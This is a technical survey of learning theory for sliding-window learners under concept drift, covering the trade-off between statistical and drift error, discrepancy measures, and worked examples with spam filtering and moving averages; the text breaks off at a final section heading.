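# Learning from a sliding window when the target drifts: recent examples against more examples

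## Learning from examples when the target moves

A learner with a sliding window trains only on the last m examples and refits as new ones arrive. People use sliding windows when what they want to predict changes over time, as in spam filtering. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, followed the vocabulary of one archive of spam week by week through 2002. Words like "nigeria" and "assistance" went from weak to strong evidence of spam when a money-transfer scam became common. In April 2003, ads for "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards flooded inboxes, but the campaign soon died down and most of its distinctive vocabulary lost its predictive value. Spammers also disguised words to get past filters, writing "v.ia.g.ra" once filters searched for "viagra".

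Suppose the owner of such a filter has two years of mail, sorted into spam and legitimate. The filter could train on all of it or only on the last m messages. The full archive is large, but much of it is spam of kinds that nobody sends any more. Mail from the last few weeks is up to date, but there may be too little of it to learn from.

The harm from ageing training data varies a good deal. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, trained a random forest (a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees) to recognise phishing links. When trained on links from 2016, it caught 86% of that year's phishing links in cross-validation and 57% of those from 2024. Forests trained on links from 2019 and 2021 caught 68% and 69% of the 2024 phishing links. Each year contributed about 10,000 links, so quantity does not explain the difference. But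 each year's links came from a separate dataset, so some of the difference may reflect how the links were collected.

That caution applies even more to *SpamDam* (2024), which reports that a text-message classifier trained on 2012 data caught 71% of the spam from early 2022, while one trained on data up to the end of 2018 caught 99%. But the 2012 messages came from a different collection, and the 2018 model's training data included messages from the two social networks that supplied the test data. The 2018 model's catch rate stayed at 98% to 99% from 2019 to 2023. Much of the apparent ageing is probably due to the change of source. The newer models also kept all the old messages in their training sets, with no visible harm. Ageing can be slow for email too. In one of its two test collections, the threat detector *AURA* (2026) has F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall, with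 a maximum of 1) above 0.95 on mail from 2017 to 2021, and between 0.92 and 0.94 on mail from 2022 to 2025.

### When nothing changes

In supervised learning, a learner receives examples, each an input x with its correct label y, and has to find a rule that labels new inputs. A loss function scores each prediction. For yes/no labels, the loss is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the fraction of mistakes. The learner picks its rule from a fixed set, called the hypothesis class. The most common method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the hypothesis with the lowest average loss on the training examples.

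The simplest useful class is the set of thresholds on a line. Let x be a number between 0 and 1, say a suspicion score for a message. Each hypothesis has a threshold θ and labels a message as spam when x is at least θ. ERM picks a threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on the training messages.

Standard theory assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that all of them, including future ones, come from the same probability distribution and no draw influences another. Under this assumption, the training average is a fair estimate of future performance, and it improves with more examples. If a single hypothesis errs on 10% of all inputs, its observed error rate will typically be within about 3 percentage points of the true rate on 100 examples and within about 0.3 points on 10,000. The uncertainty shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of examples,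 so halving it takes four times the data.

ERM is harder than estimating one error rate, because it picks the hypothesis with the lowest error on the sample from many, and some have low error by luck. The richer the class, the more likely this is. The VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures this richness for yes/no classifiers. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds, which label points above a cutoff "yes" and points below it "no", have d = 1. They can label a single point either way, but they cannot label the lower of two points "yes" and the higher one "no". Intervals, which label points between two endpoints "yes", have d = 2. They can label two points in all four ways, but they cannot label three points in a row "yes", "no", "yes".

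With m i.i.d. examples and a class of VC dimension d, the largest gap between training error and true error across all hypotheses is of order √(d/m). The threshold learner does better with clean labels, because it only has to place θ between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes", and the distance between them shrinks roughly as 1/m. Both bounds fall with every added example, so a learner with i.i.d. data has no reason to discard any.

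### What can change

*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines a concept as the joint distribution P(X,Y) of inputs and labels, so any change in that distribution counts as drift. The distribution can be split into P(X), how often each kind of input occurs, and P(Y|X), how likely each label is for a given input. In one of the paper's examples, a factory makes two products in equal numbers, and 10% of each are defective. The factory then halves the first product's defect rate, which changes P(Y|X) but leaves P(X), the mix of products, the same. If the factory had instead made more of the first product at the old defect rates, only P(X) would have changed.

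Researchers call a change in P(Y|X) real drift, and a change in P(X) alone virtual drift or covariate shift. From here on, "concept drift" means only real drift, a change over time in the relation between inputs and labels. A change in the inputs alone leaves old labels correct, but it can still increase error when the hypothesis class is too simple for the task. For instance, a straight line fitted to a curve fits best where the old inputs were, and may fit poorly where the new ones are.

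Drift also differs in pace. Abrupt drift replaces one concept with another between one example and the next, as when a new tax law takes effect on a fixed date. Gradual drift takes many steps. Some authors divide gradual drift into two kinds. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) reserves "gradual" for a transition in which examples come from both the old concept and the new one, and uses "incremental" for a single concept that moves continuously. Below, "gradual" covers both unless the difference matters. In recurring drift, an earlier concept returns. Fawcett found that the word "christmas" surged in the 2002 spam late in the year, and presumed that it returns every winter.

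How the target drifts affects how well a window works. After one abrupt change, the ideal window reaches back exactly to the change, because earlier examples may be out of date. Gradual drift has no such boundary. Recurring drift is hard for any window to handle, because last December's messages become useful again long after a short window has dropped them.

### An old example as a wrong label

If the threshold was 0.5 last month and is 0.6 today, a message that scored 0.55 last month was correctly labelled spam then but would be legitimate now. For a learner estimating today's threshold, that old example is mislabelled, although nobody made an error. A message that scored 0.9 is spam under both rules and is as useful as ever, so drift makes only some of the old labels wrong. *Learning Time-varying Concepts* (Kuh, Petsche and Rivest, 1990) describes a case in which all the old positive labels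 stay correct because the set of positive inputs only grows.

The learner usually cannot tell which old examples have outdated labels, but it can bound their expected share. Suppose the target changes its answer on at most a fraction Δ of inputs at each step. Then an example that is i steps old has an outdated label with probability at most iΔ. Averaged over a window of m examples, the expected share of outdated labels is at most (m+1)Δ/2. With Δ = 0.001, this bound is about 5% for a window of 100 and about 20% for a window of 400. Helmbold and Long (1994) analyse such windows in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* under the heading of "increasingly unreliable evidence".

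Outdated labels differ from ordinary label noise because they cluster in one region and all err in the same direction. If an annotator flips 20% of labels at random, the correct label still has the majority everywhere, and more data will reveal it. But if the threshold rises steadily by Δ per step and inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, most examples in the window just below the current threshold date from when the threshold was lower and are labeled "yes". ERM follows the majority, so it settles about mΔ/2 behind the true threshold. With Δ = 0.001 and m = 400, the lag is 0.2, so ERM misclassifies one input in five. Adding still older examples increases the lag.

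### Protocol and notation

At each step t = 1, 2, 3, and so on, there is a current target fₜ. The learner receives one input xₜ, drawn at random from a distribution D, predicts its label, and then sees the correct label yₜ. After T steps it has T examples and must predict the label of example T+1. A learner with window size m runs ERM on the last m examples. If m = T, it trains on all T examples.

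The drift rate Δ is an upper bound on the change per step. For a moving target with a fixed distribution of inputs, it is the smallest number for which

Pr[fₜ(x) ≠ fₜ₊₁(x)] ≤ Δ at every step t,

where x is a random draw from D. In other settings the whole distribution of examples moves, and Δ then bounds the distance between one step's distribution and the next. That distance needs a definition. A common choice is total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any single event. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998) combines the two, with a target and an input distribution that both change slowly.

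One example per step is a severe restriction because the learner never sees two draws from the same moment, so it can't directly measure how far the distribution has moved since the previous step. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, keep this restriction and contrast it with work in which the learner may take several samples at each step. They evaluate the learner on the distribution at step T instead of T+1, a difference of one step of drift. The examples in their setting are independent but not identically distributed.

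In the realisable setting, at every moment some hypothesis in the class is perfectly right. The threshold example is realisable, since each fₜ is itself a threshold. The agnostic setting drops this assumption. Labels may be noisy, or the truth may be more complicated than anything in the class, and the natural yardstick is then the error of the best available hypothesis at that moment. (Research on online learning often adds up the losses over the whole period instead and compares the total with that of the best hypothesis at each moment, a difference called dynamic regret.)

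The word "window" has two other common uses, and neither refers to m. The first is the lookback window, which is the length of a forecasting model's input. For example, a model might predict tomorrow's electricity demand from the last seven days of readings, after being fitted to three years of such seven-day stretches. Its lookback window is seven days, and its training window is three years. Its builders could drop the first two years of training data without changing the lookback window. The second is a language model's context window, which is the amount of text the model can process at once when it produces an answer. The length of the context window doesn't affect which examples set the model's parameters.

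### Origins of the formal problem

Kuh, Petsche and Rivest had in mind signals that change over time, such as faces that age, voices that change with fatigue or illness, and sensors that drift as their parts wear out. Learning theory at the time assumed a fixed target, which could be any member of a class. Kuh and colleagues added an adversary who may change the target, within limits, and described a "memory-based tracker" that keeps a sliding window of recent examples. They found that after a change, this tracker recovers as fast as a learner starting from scratch on a fixed target.

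Kuh, Petsche and Rivest's second paper, *Incrementally Learning Time-varying Half-planes* (1991), studied incremental trackers, which store no window and adjust the current hypothesis as examples arrive. The target is a dividing line through the origin that an adversary rotates a little at every step, and the trackers revise their hypothesis only after a mistake. Even a tracker that discovers the exact target after each mistake can have a mistake rate of √(2Δ/π) − 2Δ/π. When the target moves by Δ = 1% per step, that rate is about 7%.

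Helmbold and Long (1991), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples*, gave the problem the form that most later theory builds on. Their 1994 journal version introduces it with a Rip van Winkle who wakes now and then instead of sleeping for twenty years straight. Each time he wakes, he hears of one possible course of action, has to say whether it is appropriate given the current state of the world, and learns the answer just before he falls asleep again. The problem is to find how long he can nap without losing touch with the world. Helmbold and Long let him use only his most recent wakings and choose the state of the world that disagrees with the fewest of them, which is ERM on a window. They showed that, for a desired error rate ε, he can keep up with a drift rate of order ε²/d, up to a logarithmic factor. They also suggested applying this to assembly lines, where machines slip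 slowly out of alignment and the factory needs to know how often to inspect its products, since inspecting one may destroy it.

Helmbold and Long assumed that the adversary fixes the whole sequence of targets before any examples are drawn at random. For many of their main results, Kuh and colleagues instead allowed an adversary who knows which examples the learner has already seen. An ageing sensor fits the first assumption well, while spammers, who rewrite their messages in response to the filters that block them, are closer to the second.

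## The two errors of a window: too few examples and out-of-date examples

ERM picks the hypothesis that did best on the last m examples, but the learner needs the one that does best now. These can differ because the m examples are only a sample, so a hypothesis can do well on them by luck. They can also differ because most of the examples come from the past, so a hypothesis can do well on them by fitting conditions that no longer hold. A longer window reduces the effect of luck but usually includes examples that are more out of date.

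### Separating the two errors

Let step T be the present, as Mazzetto and Upfal do. For any hypothesis h, define:

- N(h), for "now": the expected loss of h on the present distribution.
- W(h), for "window": the average of its expected losses on the m distributions that generated the window.
- S(h), for "sample": its average loss on the m examples themselves.

The learner wants N(h) but can compute only S(h). W(h) links them. It is the value that S(h) would approach if the learner could draw many examples at every step in the window instead of one. Adding and subtracting it gives

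N(h) − S(h) = [W(h) − S(h)] + [N(h) − W(h)].

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so |N(h) − S(h)| ≤ |W(h) − S(h)| + |N(h) − W(h)|. This holds for every hypothesis, including the one with the largest gap between N and S. Call that largest gap G. Then

G ≤ max |W(h) − S(h)| + max |N(h) − W(h)|,

where each maximum runs over the whole hypothesis class. The term with W and S is the statistical error, and the term with N and W is the drift error. So far the argument has assumed nothing about how the distribution moves, or about whether the examples are independent. Assumptions enter only when someone estimates how large each term is.

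The earlier example of the rising threshold, with Δ = 0.001 and m = 400, shows the difference. Suppose the threshold is now 0.6, so the oldest examples in the window date from a threshold of about 0.2. A hypothesis with its threshold at 0.6 makes no errors now, so N = 0, but it disagrees with the thresholds in the window on an average of 20% of inputs, so W = 0.2. A hypothesis at 0.4 has N = 0.2 and W = 0.1. The worse hypothesis therefore has the lower error on the window, and more examples from the same 400 steps would only make a learner more certain to choose it.

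### Why ERM loses at most twice the gap

Let ĥ be the hypothesis that ERM picks and h* the best one for the present. Three inequalities connect them:

N(ĥ) ≤ S(ĥ) + G, because no hypothesis has a gap larger than G.

S(ĥ) ≤ S(h*), because ERM picks the lowest average loss on the sample.

S(h*) ≤ N(h*) + G, again because of the limit on the gap.

Together they give N(ĥ) − N(h*) ≤ 2G. The left side is the excess risk, the extra loss from using ĥ instead of the best available hypothesis, h*. The bound has a factor of 2 because the window may understate the loss of ĥ and overstate the loss of h*, each by as much as G.

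Both happen in the threshold example. With enough examples at each step for S to match W, ERM would pick 0.4. Its risk is lower on the window than it is now, while the correct threshold's risk is higher on the window than it is now. G is 0.2, so the inequality allows an excess risk of up to 0.4, and the actual excess is 0.2.

### The size of the statistical error

For losses between 0 and 1, the expected statistical error on a window of drifting examples is at most a constant times √(d/m), the same order as for i.i.d. data. The bound still holds under drift because, as Hanneke and Yang (2019) point out in *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes*, the standard proof needs only independence, not identical distributions.

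The proof compares the window with an imaginary second sample, which has one new example from each of the same m distributions. Each example in the window has the same distribution as its imaginary counterpart, so swapping the two leaves all probabilities unchanged. This is true even if the distribution changes from one example in the window to the next. Swapping pairs at random reduces the problem to finding how closely the losses of some hypothesis in the class can match a random pattern of plus and minus signs. A class of VC dimension d can achieve a match of order √(d/m) on average.

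The average size of this best match is the Rademacher complexity. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) states its bounds in terms of Rademacher complexity because it also covers losses other than right or wrong and can give a tighter bound than the VC dimension. The bounds include another term to allow for samples whose gap is larger than expected. This term again requires only that the examples be independent. Replacing one example changes the average loss by at most 1/m, so large deviations from the expected gap are rare.

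The order √(d/m) applies to the agnostic setting. An observed error rate fluctuates most when the true rate is near one half. On 400 examples, its standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, but 0.5 points if the true rate is 1%. In the realisable setting with slow drift, the hypotheses that ERM might pick all have low error on the window, so the smaller fluctuations are what matter. Hanneke, Kanade and Yang therefore use a statistical term of order (d/m) log(m/d) in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015). This term falls much faster than √(d/m) as m grows.

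### Three bounds on the drift error

The drift error compares the present with an average of past distributions, which the learner cannot observe. Theorists replace it with quantities that are easier to limit by assumption. Define the distance between two steps as the largest difference, over all hypotheses in the class, between the expected losses at those steps. Mazzetto and Upfal list three upper bounds on the drift error, each at least as large as the one before:

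1. the average distance between the present and the steps in the window;
2. the largest of those distances;
3. the sum of the distances between consecutive steps in the window.

The average distance is a valid bound because N(h) − W(h) is an average of differences, one for each step. Choosing the worst hypothesis separately at each step gives a total at least as large as choosing one worst hypothesis for the whole window. An average cannot exceed its largest term, which gives the second bound. The third follows from applying the triangle inequality across the steps between each past step and the present. If no change between consecutive steps exceeds Δ, the sum is at most (m − 1)Δ, which most authors round up to mΔ.

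How loose each bound is depends on the kind of drift. The table shows four cases for m = 400. In the first three, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the labels follow a threshold exactly. In the fourth, the learner has only two hypotheses, "everything is spam" and "nothing is spam".

| What happened in the window | Drift error | Average distance | Largest distance | Sum of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
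| The threshold rose by 0.001 per step | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The threshold jumped by 0.3 after the 20 oldest examples | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The threshold alternated between 0.60 and 0.61 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 3.99 |
| The share of spam alternated between 40% and 60%, and is 50% now | about 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | about 80 |

For steady drift, even the sum of steps is only twice the drift error. But the sum greatly overestimates the error when the target moves back and forth, because it adds up movements that cancel. A value of 3.99 gives no information about an error rate, which cannot exceed 1. Mazzetto and Upfal construct a similar case, in which the labels in two small intervals flip at every step. The sum grows without limit, although every past distribution stays within Δ of the present one.

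In the first three rows, the average distance equals the drift error. This always holds in the realisable setting when the input distribution stays the same, because the present target has no error now and its average error on the window is the average share of inputs on which the old targets disagree with it. In the last row, the old distributions differ from the present one in opposite directions and average out to it, so the average distance overestimates the drift error.

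Hanneke, Kanade and Yang use a drift term that lies between these bounds. They add up the steps since each example in the window, then average these sums over the examples. In the second row this also gives 0.015, because only 20 of the 400 examples are older than the jump. Their bound therefore remains useful when the target occasionally changes completely, as long as the window contains few examples from before the change.

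With the loosest of the three bounds, the expected excess risk in the agnostic setting is at most

2(c√(d/m) + mΔ),

where c is a constant. The first term falls as m grows and the second rises, so some intermediate m minimises the sum.

### What counts as distance

The drift rate Δ depends on how change is measured. Helmbold and Long use the probability that successive targets disagree, which cannot describe a change in the inputs. Total variation also covers changes in the inputs, because it compares the joint distributions of inputs and labels. The bounds above use the discrepancy, which is the largest difference in expected loss. Mohri and Muñoz Medina took it from work on domain adaptation, which studies learners that train on one distribution and predict on another, and adapted it to drift.

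In the realisable setting, all three measures agree when the input distribution is fixed. Suppose two successive targets disagree on 1% of inputs. The probability of drawing one of those inputs with its old label falls from 0.01 before the change to zero after it, so the total variation is 0.01. The old target's error rises from zero to 0.01, so the discrepancy is also 0.01.

Total variation and discrepancy differ when the change is in a feature that no hypothesis in the class uses. Suppose all of last month's messages had fewer than 1,000 characters and all of today's have more. The suspicion scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both months, and a message is spam if it scores at least 0.6. The event "fewer than 1,000 characters" had probability 1 last month and has probability 0 today, so the total variation is 1, its maximum. But each hypothesis is a threshold c on the score, and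 it misclassifies a fraction |c − 0.6| of messages in both months, so the discrepancy is zero. Last month's messages are therefore as useful to this learner as today's, even though a bound based on total variation would give no useful guarantee for learning from them.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina give a geometric version. The inputs are points in the plane, spread evenly over a tall rectangle. The rectangle extends upwards from a central square before the drift, and downwards from the same square after it. The hypotheses depend only on the horizontal coordinate. As the rectangles get taller, the total variation between the two distributions approaches 1, but the discrepancy stays at zero.

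Discrepancy depends on the class, so drift that is harmless for one class can be harmful for a richer one. Suppose we add the rule "spam if the score is at least 0.6 and the message has fewer than 1,000 characters" to the spam filter's thresholds. This rule makes no errors on last month's mail, so ERM could return it instead of the correct rule. On today's mail it misses all the spam, which makes up 40% of messages. Adding the rule therefore raises the discrepancy from zero to at least 0.4.

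Hanneke and Yang note that discrepancy never exceeds total variation when losses lie between 0 and 1. Replacing total variation with discrepancy in a bound therefore makes the bound tighter or leaves it unchanged. But estimating discrepancy requires labelled examples from both distributions, which a learner with one example per step does not have. Mohri and Muñoz Medina also describe a version that needs no labels. For yes/no classifiers, it is the largest change in how often any two hypotheses in the class disagree. They suggest estimating it from each day's unlabelled mail, assuming the distribution does not change within a day. This version depends only on the inputs, so it is zero when the messages stay the same and only their correct labels change, however severe the drift. It limits the drift error only when the labelling rule stays fixed and belongs to the class.

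Even the labelled discrepancy can overstate the harm from drift. Suppose the labels are readings from a sensor that becomes noisier but stays right on average. The expected squared error of every hypothesis rises by the same amount, so the discrepancy is positive even though the best hypothesis has not changed. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, avoid this by comparing the best predictor for the window's average distribution with the best predictor for the present. These are the same in the sensor example, so their drift error is zero. But this error depends on how the best predictor moves, which a learner can seldom know. Brock and Nagler work it out for particular kinds of drift, such as smooth change and sudden breaks.

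### When examples depend on one another

Dependence between examples invalidates the estimate √(d/m) for the statistical error, but doesn't affect the central inequality or the three bounds on the drift error. Suppose a spammer sends every message to 100 addresses, and the archive holds all the copies. A window of 1,000 messages then contains only ten different ones, and ERM generalises from it about as well as from ten examples. Brock and Nagler analyse a similar process, in which consecutive observations share the same random noise, and prove that no method of estimating averages can recover the lost information.

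Hanneke and Yang deal with dependence that fades over time. They describe it with a mixing coefficient βₖ, which measures how far events up to one step and events at least k steps later are from being independent. It is zero for independent examples. Their learner spaces its examples out, training on only every k-th one in the window, which leaves about n = m/k. In total variation, the joint distribution of these n examples differs from that of independent ones by at most (n − 1)βₖ. The bound on the expected excess risk becomes

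2 × (average drift since each example used) + c√(d/n) + nβₖ.

With m = 1,000 and k = 10, the learner trains on 100 examples, and the statistical term is about 3.2 times as large as it would be with 1,000 independent ones. The last term is small only if β₁₀ is well below 1/100. Wider spacing reduces βₖ only if the dependence fades with time, and it leaves fewer examples unless the learner lengthens the window and accepts more drift.

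Spacing out the training examples can greatly reduce their number. Suppose the total drift stays below a fixed limit for all time and βₖ falls as 1/k. At step 1,000,000, Hanneke and Yang's formulas give a window of about 100,000 examples and a spacing of about 1,000, so the learner trains on only about 100 examples. The average excess risk over T steps still tends to zero as T grows, but the guaranteed rate is only T^(−1/6).

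Dependence also makes "the present distribution" ambiguous. The distribution of tomorrow's weather as seen years in advance differs from its distribution given a storm today. Hanneke and Yang measure excess risk against the best function for the distribution as seen in advance, so a forecaster who uses today's storm well could beat that benchmark. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, drop the requirement that dependence fades. Their bounds use a different discrepancy, which the learner can estimate from data under further assumptions.

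### When a longer window has less drift error

The bound mΔ rises with every added example, but the drift error itself may not. After an abrupt change, the drift error is zero for any window that contains only examples from after the change. If the window also includes earlier examples, Brock and Nagler's bound on the drift error grows with their share of the window. For squared loss, the resulting excess risk depends on the square of that share. If the change was 100 examples ago and m = 110, the share is about 9% and its square is below 1%. When the change was small, the ten earlier examples can therefore reduce the statistical error by more than they add in drift error, so the best window can extend slightly past the change.

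Recurring drift can make the drift error fall as the window grows. Suppose two targets that disagree on 30% of inputs alternate every 100 examples, and the current turn is just ending. A window of 100 has no drift error. At m = 200, half the examples follow the other target and the drift error is 0.15. At m = 300, only a third do, and it drops to 0.10, before rising to 0.15 again at m = 400. The central inequality holds at all these lengths, but the falling statistical error no longer meets a rising drift error at a single point. A learner that lengthens its window until it detects drift will stop soon after the first 100 examples, though 300 might have been better if the labels are noisy enough. The guarantee for Mazzetto and Upfal's method of choosing m depends on the largest distance in the window, which never falls as m grows, so it doesn't ensure that the method will find a longer window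 whose errors cancel.

### When the bound is far from the error

For the threshold that rises by 0.001 per step, Mohri and Muñoz Medina's bound is well above the actual error. With m = 400, their drift term, (m + 1)Δ, is 0.40, and their term for an unlucky sample adds 0.14 at 95% confidence. Before adding the term for the complexity of the class, the bound on the excess risk is already at least 0.54, which is more than the 0.5 error of a coin flip. ERM on this window errs on only about 20% of inputs.

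No one can tighten the bound by more than a constant factor for all problems at once. Mazzetto and Upfal take any schedule that limits how far the distribution m steps back may lie from the present one. They add this limit to √(d/m) and find the smallest sum over all m. If that smallest sum is below 1/3, then for every algorithm there is a sequence of distributions, obeying the schedule, on which its excess risk is at least a constant fraction of the smallest sum with probability at least 1/8. The sequence may depend on the algorithm. These sequences are worst cases, and a particular problem can be much easier.

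A loose bound does more damage when the learner uses it to choose m, because overstating the statistical error leads the learner to pick too long a window. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, studies this problem for estimating how often each of k possible items occurs, such as the products that an online shop sells. The worst-case statistical error in total variation is of order √(k/m). With 10,000 products and 10,000 sales, this is of order 1, so the bound is uninformative. But if 100 products account for 99% of sales in equal shares, and the rest share the remaining 1%, a bound that uses the actual frequencies puts the expected error at no more than 0.11 for independent sales with no drift. Mazzetto's method estimates this smaller error from the data and uses it to choose the window.

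If the bound overstates the drift, the learner picks too short a window. In an extreme case that Mazzetto and Upfal describe, the learner assumes a drift rate Δ above zero, but the distribution never moves. If the learner sets the window length m in advance to suit Δ, it keeps discarding good examples, and its guaranteed error stays the same however long the archive becomes.

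## A worked case: estimating an average that moves

For one simple problem, the exact error of a window is easy to compute, so bounds are unnecessary. At each step, a learner takes one noisy reading of an average that moves, and it estimates the current average from the last m readings.

Let y₁ be the latest reading, y₂ the one before it, and so on. Let μᵢ be the true mean when yᵢ arrived, and μ₀ the mean at the next step. Each reading is yᵢ = μᵢ + eᵢ, where the noise terms eᵢ are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The learner estimates μ₀ with the average of y₁ to yₘ. This is ERM with squared loss, because the average of a set of numbers is the constant with the lowest average squared loss on them. The excess risk of any estimate is its squared distance from μ₀.

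Subtracting μ₀ from the estimate leaves two parts:

estimate − μ₀ = (average of the eᵢ) − B, where B is the average of μ₀ − μᵢ over the window.

When we square this and take the expectation, the cross term vanishes, because the noise has mean zero. Each of the m noise terms contributes σ²/m² to the variance, so together they contribute σ²/m. Therefore

expected squared error = σ²/m + B².

The first part is the squared statistical error and the second is the squared drift error. Only B depends on how the mean moves.

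### Steady drift

Suppose the mean rises by Δ at every step. Then μ₀ − μᵢ = iΔ, and B = Δ(1 + 2 + … + m)/m = Δ(m+1)/2. The expected squared error is

σ²/m + Δ²(m+1)²/4.

Setting the derivative of the error with respect to m to zero gives −σ²/m² + Δ²(m+1)/2 = 0, or m²(m+1) = 2σ²/Δ². Unless the window is very short, m+1 is close to m, so the best window is near the cube root of 2σ²/Δ². With σ = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the best window is about 27. The error is 0.103 at m = 10, 0.057 at m = 27 and 0.265 at m = 100.

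At the best window, Δ²m³ is about 2σ², so the drift part is about half the statistical part. The smallest mean squared error is then about 1.5σ²/m, or 1.19σ^(4/3)Δ^(2/3). Its square root, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, grows as Δ^(1/3). Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, obtain the same powers for any mean that moves by at most Δ per step, with a best window of order Δ^(−2/3) and an error of order Δ^(1/3).

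Because of the cube root, the best window changes slowly. If the drift becomes eight times slower, or the standard deviation of the noise eight times larger, the best window is only four times longer. If the learner estimates d averages at once, each with noise variance σ², and Δ is the distance that the whole vector moves per step, the statistical part becomes dσ²/m. The best window then grows as the cube root of d, so it is ten times longer for a thousand averages than for one.

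The error is also fairly flat near its minimum. In the example, every window from 20 to 35 gives an error within 8% of the best. Further away, a window that is too long raises the error more than one that is too short by the same factor. Doubling the window to 54 raises the error by 66%, while halving it to 14 raises it by 36%.

A learner who knew that the drift was steady would fit a straight line to the readings and extend it by one step instead of averaging them. This estimate has no drift error. Its expected squared error for m readings is σ²(4m+2)/(m(m−1)), which is 0.041 for 100 readings and 0.010 for 400. A short window is appropriate only when the learner can't describe how the mean moves.

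### A random walk

Now suppose the mean takes a random step each time, with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and the steps are independent. The difference μ₀ − μᵢ is the sum of the last i steps. The latest step appears in all m of these differences, the one before it in m − 1 of them, and so on, so B is a sum of steps with weights m/m, (m−1)/m, …, 1/m. Independent steps have variances that add, so the expected value of B² is

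τ²(1² + 2² + … + m²)/m² = τ²(m+1)(2m+1)/(6m),

which is close to τ²m/3 for long windows. The total error is about σ²/m + τ²m/3. It is smallest when the two parts are equal, at m = √3 σ/τ, or about 1.73σ/τ. With σ = 1 and τ = 0.01, that is 173.

| Window m | Statistical part | Drift part, steady | Total, steady | Drift part, random walk | Total, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1000 | 0.0030 | 0.1030 | 0.0004 | 0.1004 |
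| 27 | 0.0370 | 0.0196 | 0.0566 | 0.0010 | 0.0380 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.2550 | 0.2650 | 0.0034 | 0.0134 |
| 173 | 0.0058 | 0.7569 | 0.7627 | 0.0058 | 0.0116 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 4.0200 | 4.0225 | 0.0134 | 0.0159 |

The steps are the same size in both cases, but random steps partly cancel. After 100 steps, the steadily drifting mean has moved by 1, while the random walk has typically moved by about 0.1.

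This means that the drift rate alone does not determine the best window. A mean that goes up or down by exactly 0.01 at random obeys the same limit, Δ = 0.01, as one that always goes up. A learner who knows only this limit and prepares for the worst case will use 27 readings. If the mean is in fact a random walk, the resulting error is more than three times the smallest possible. The opposite mistake, using 173 readings when the drift is steady, multiplies the error by 13. (For a random walk with a long history, the best weighted average uses exponentially declining weights instead of a window, as Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, show.)

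### One jump

Suppose instead that the mean jumped once, by J, and that n readings have arrived since. A window of up to n readings has no drift error. In a longer window, a share s = (m−n)/m of the readings comes from before the jump, and their means are off by J. So B has size Js, and the error is σ²/m + J²s². *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2010) derives the same expression for forecasts of the next reading, with an extra σ² for that reading's noise.

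With σ = 1 and n = 20, if the jump was 1, a window of 20 has an error of 0.05 and a window of 100 has an error of 0.65. If the jump was 0.1, the window of 20 still has an error of 0.05, but the window of 100 has an error of only 0.016. Its 80 older readings add some drift error, but they reduce the error from noise by more. The two windows are equally good when the jump is 0.25.

To find the best window, write the error in terms of s. Since 1/m = (1−s)/n, the error is

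σ²(1−s)/n + J²s².

Its derivative is zero at s = σ²/(2nJ²), so the error is smallest when this share of the readings comes from before the jump. When s is below 1, including these older readings reduces the error by a proportion s/2 compared with using only new ones. The table shows the result for an archive of 100 readings.

| Size of jump | Error at m = 20 | Error at m = 100 | Best m | Error at best m |
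|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0500 | 0.0164 | 100 | 0.0164 |
| 0.2 | 0.0500 | 0.0356 | 53 | 0.0344 |
| 0.5 | 0.0500 | 0.1700 | 22 | 0.0475 |
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.6500 | 21 | 0.0499 |

Even after a jump as large as the noise, the best window includes one old reading, although the benefit is negligible. For small jumps, the formula gives a share above 1, which means every old reading helps. With 20 new readings, this happens when the jump is below σ/√(2n), or 0.16, whatever the length of the archive. For an archive of only 100 readings, the limit is slightly higher, at 0.18, according to the formula of Pesaran and colleagues.

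The idea of using data from before a break comes from Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. They study regression models for economic forecasting, which were usually fitted only to data from after the last break. They show that the ideal share of older data is larger when the break is small, when few new observations have arrived, and when the noise increased at the break, since the older readings are then more precise than the new ones. For example, suppose the mean jumped by 1 and the 20 new readings have a standard deviation of 2. By their formula, old readings should make up 10% of the window if their standard deviation was also 2, and 15% if it was 1.

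This advantage is hard to obtain in practice because the formula requires the date and size of the break, which the forecaster has to estimate. In one of Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, a small break occurred 25 observations before the end of a series of 100. Forecasts fitted only to data after the estimated break had 86% of the mean squared error of forecasts fitted to all the data. When the forecaster also used the formula to decide how much older data to add, the figure was 88%. Knowing the true date lowered these figures to 75% and 77%, but adding older data still gave slightly worse forecasts because the forecaster had to estimate the size of the break. The formula is therefore more useful as evidence that pooling data across a small break can help than as a method for choosing how much older data to include.

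### Equal path lengths, different windows

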